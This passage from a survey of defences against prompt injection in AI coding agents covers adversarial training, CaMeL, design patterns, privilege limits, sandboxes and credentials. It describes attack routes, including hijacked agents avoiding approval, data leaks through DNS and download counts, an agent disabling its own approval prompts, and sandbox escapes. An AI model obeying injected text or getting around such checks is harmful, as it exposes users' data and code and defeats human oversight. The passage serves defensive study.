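The team also trained on injections that another model had refined over 240 attempts each. They then let an automated attacker make up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo cases. The attacker succeeded in 8.8% of the cases, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The model still completed ordinary tasks as well as before.

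This is a large improvement, but all the adaptive attackers were programs, and Nasr and colleagues had found that human attackers did better than automated ones. The method also assumes that the harness labels every piece of text correctly, and it excludes tasks in which the agent should follow outside instructions, such as setting up a downloaded project.

OpenAI did something similar on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model alongside several defending models. The attacker earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted it and finished their task. OpenAI then used the attacker, GPT-Red, to help train GPT-5.6.

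GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time in scenarios from Gray Swan's competition. The test left out the safeguards that surround the model in OpenAI's products. GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% on attacks and settings that OpenAI had kept out of training. The team calls robustness "far from solved".

Two other facts support that caution. GPT-Red was not allowed to alter a user's AGENTS.md, so its failures are weak evidence about rule files, the route by which attacks succeeded most often in the GitInject tests. The small GPT-5.6 Luna still followed eight of the real attacks that Nakibly and Babo collected from GitHub.

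### CaMeL on a harmless task

CaMeL, published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, limits what can happen if a model follows hostile text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) illustrates the approach with a user who wants to email today's schedule to the boss, whose address we can assume the user supplies.

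1. A trusted model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program:

```
schedule = read_calendar("today")
message = second_model("Make this a list", schedule)
send_email(boss_address, message)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It records that the value called `schedule` came from the calendar, where other people can add text through invitations.
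3. A second model, which has no tools, turns the schedule into a list. The interpreter stores the result as `message` and records that it also depends on the calendar.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the call against a policy. The address came from the user, so it sends the message.

Suppose an invitation contains an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger. The second model might follow it, but it can only produce text. The program has no line that reads the inbox or adds another recipient, so the worst result is a strange or false email to the boss.

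Recording where data came from matters when a program has to take an address from outside text. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) gives the example of a policy that blocks a payment because the recipient's details came from an email. A system that checked only whether the agent had permission to make payments would allow this one.

The design has drawbacks. Someone has to write the policies, and *AgentGuardian* (2026) notes that systems of this kind may need extensive changes to the software around the model. Some related designs let the planning model read outside text and then treat all its later actions as untrusted. According to *Kairos* (2026), these designs can block even actions the user requested, such as adding a summary of a downloaded paper to a local file.

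Planning in advance is particularly difficult for a coding agent because it can't know which file to change until it has read the bug report and the code. *Trident* (2026) compares earlier systems and reports that none both kept raw outside text away from the planner and let the planner choose a new consequential action based on what that text revealed. Trident tries to do both by limiting how much the planner can learn from untrusted data during a task.

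### Design patterns and limits on privilege

CaMeL is an example of one of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | Restriction | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never reads their results | Nothing through the results |
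| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual model | The model with tools handles outside text only through named placeholders | Falsify the value behind a placeholder |
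| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before reading outside text | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the initial query but not the reply |

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" describes several designs for a coding agent, the safest of which uses two models. One reads outside code and documentation and converts it into a strict description of the available functions, with names limited to, say, 30 characters. The other writes code using only that description. The conversion is likely to remove injections, but it is also likely to remove the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. The design would also not suit bug reports, because their useful content is mostly ordinary prose.

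David C recommends a simpler principle, which came from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent that had read a stranger's issue could then do only what the stranger could, such as comment or propose a change for a maintainer to review. It could not read private repositories or publish a release.

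The agent would still be useful for fixing bugs in many public projects. The principle is harder to apply when an agent reads text from several people in one session, because it should then have only the privileges that all of them share.

Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted text, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision.

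The rule is broader than Willison's lethal trifecta because it covers changing things as well as sending data. But it still permits an agent that reads strangers' text and changes things if it has no access to anything sensitive. Such an agent could be tricked into adding a backdoor to public code.

### Approvals for consequential actions

A person can also check a tool call before the harness carries it out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions, and that a hijacked agent can avoid asking for approval. For example, it can add a reference to a malicious package in the code instead of downloading the package itself. When the build fails, the developer may install the package without further thought.

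Human approval is most useful for a few actions with serious consequences, such as publishing a release or sending data outside the company. A system like CaMeL could show in each approval request where the recipient and the content came from, which can't be seen from the command alone.

### Sandboxes, network limits and credentials

The last group of defences limits the damage from an action that nobody stopped. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) lists three common types of sandbox. A container separates a program from others on the same machine but shares the operating system's core with them. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own operating system. gVisor places a layer of software between the program and the operating system.

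Sandboxes stop real attacks, including some in the GitInject tests, but a sandbox restricts only the tools that run inside it. An agent connected to outside services can still act through them. The code an agent writes also eventually leaves the sandbox, along with any backdoor in it. Sandboxes have flaws too. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July that leading coding agents were vulnerable to escapes.

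The harness should also prevent the agent from changing its own limits. One of the eleven system-level defences in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) does this by locking configuration files. Another checks everything the agent sends out, including the inputs to its tool calls, for credentials. Like GitHub's scan of tool calls, this check would miss private data that does not look like a credential.

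Network limits make any form of data theft harder. A list of permitted sites works only if none of those sites can pass data to an attacker, and with Claude Code, Hugging Face's public download counts could be used to do so. The limits also have to cover DNS lookups and the editor's own connections, and strict limits interfere with ordinary work.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. In the Cline incident, the outsider used the publishing token eight days after Cline removed its vulnerable workflows. If the token was stolen through those workflows, a one-hour expiry would have made it useless by then. Expiry would not stop an attacker who used the token immediately, so the credential should also cover as few projects and actions as possible.

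Organisations can also watch for attacks in progress. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their text, so a series of failed tool calls may give early warning.

### Better models or outside limits

Specialists disagree about how much an organisation should rely on the model itself to resist attacks. *GPT-Red* expresses the hope that each more robust model will help train a stronger attacker, which will then improve the next model. Recent results give this view some support. Attack success rates have fallen sharply, and most of the models that Nakibly and Babo tested resisted every real attack.

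*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that a trusted component outside the model must determine whether text counts as a command or as data. The component should base this decision on the text's source, never its content, and make it before anything runs. Otherwise, the paper argues, security depends on who finds the next exploit first. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise calls for sandboxes with minimal privileges and for software that tracks where data goes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend building agents for narrower tasks.

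The choice of defence depends largely on how much harm a single failure can do. If an agent only labels issues, a maintainer can correct the occasional mistake, so a model that resists 99% of attacks may be good enough. If the agent holds a publishing token, one successful attack could reach thousands of users, and an attacker can keep trying. In that case a limit outside the model is clearly better, because it doesn't depend on how the attack is worded.

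Limits enforced outside the agent cannot stop it from misusing actions it is allowed to take, though. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* tested agents on seL4, an operating system kernel proven to let each component change only what it has permission to change. Attacks that misused a permitted payment tool still succeeded, because permission to use the tool covered wrong payments as well as right ones. Similarly, no sandbox can detect a misleading code review.

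It makes sense to use limits enforced outside the model for any harm that a rule can describe, such as reading a key or contacting an unknown server, and to rely on the model only for the rest. The two also work well together because they fail for different reasons, whereas one cleverly worded text can fool a model and several detectors at once. People who train models do not reject outside limits. *SecPO* states that any system-level defence can work alongside its model.

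### Which defence fits which case

The table matches disclosed attacks with the defence that would most probably have stopped each one.

| Disclosed case | Defence that would probably have stopped it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot turned off its own approval prompts | A lock on configuration files | The vendor has to find every such file |
| Claude Code leaked a key through name lookups | A network limit that covers lookups | Permitted sites may pass data on |
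| An editor leaked data while fetching a schema | A network limit on the editor as well as the agent | Some editor features need the network |
| An issue made Google's triage agent publish its keys | A short list of tools, enforced by the harness | The agent could still mislabel issues |
| The Pacman issue exposed private repositories | Privileges that fall to those of the issue's author | The agent could not copy fixes between projects |
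| A form made Copilot Studio email customer records | A block on emails to outside addresses | The agent could still give staff false information |
| An invented Sentry report made agents run a package | A sandbox without credentials | The package could still alter the project's code |
| 0DIN's repository opened a connection to an attacker | A sandbox with a short list of permitted sites | Setup might fail until the developer adds a site |
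| An outsider published a version of Cline | Short-lived credentials | The attacker could use them at once |
| A stranger's rule file hid a flaw from a code review | Loading only rule files that a maintainer has accepted | A maintainer may accept a hostile file |

Detectors, marking and model training are not in the middle column because each might have stopped several of these attacks, but none could have been relied on to stop a particular one. They matter most where the harm lies in what the agent writes. In Karliner's demonstration, for example, the attacker's script was part of a web page the developer had asked for. Once the file was in the project, only a model that refused the hidden instruction or a person who noticed the script could have prevented the harm.

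Limits on the machine running the agent also do little against jailbreaks, because the attacker controls that machine and can remove them. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the group ran Claude in its own framework, so the remaining barriers were Claude's refusals, Anthropic's classifiers and the Anthropic staff who could close the accounts.
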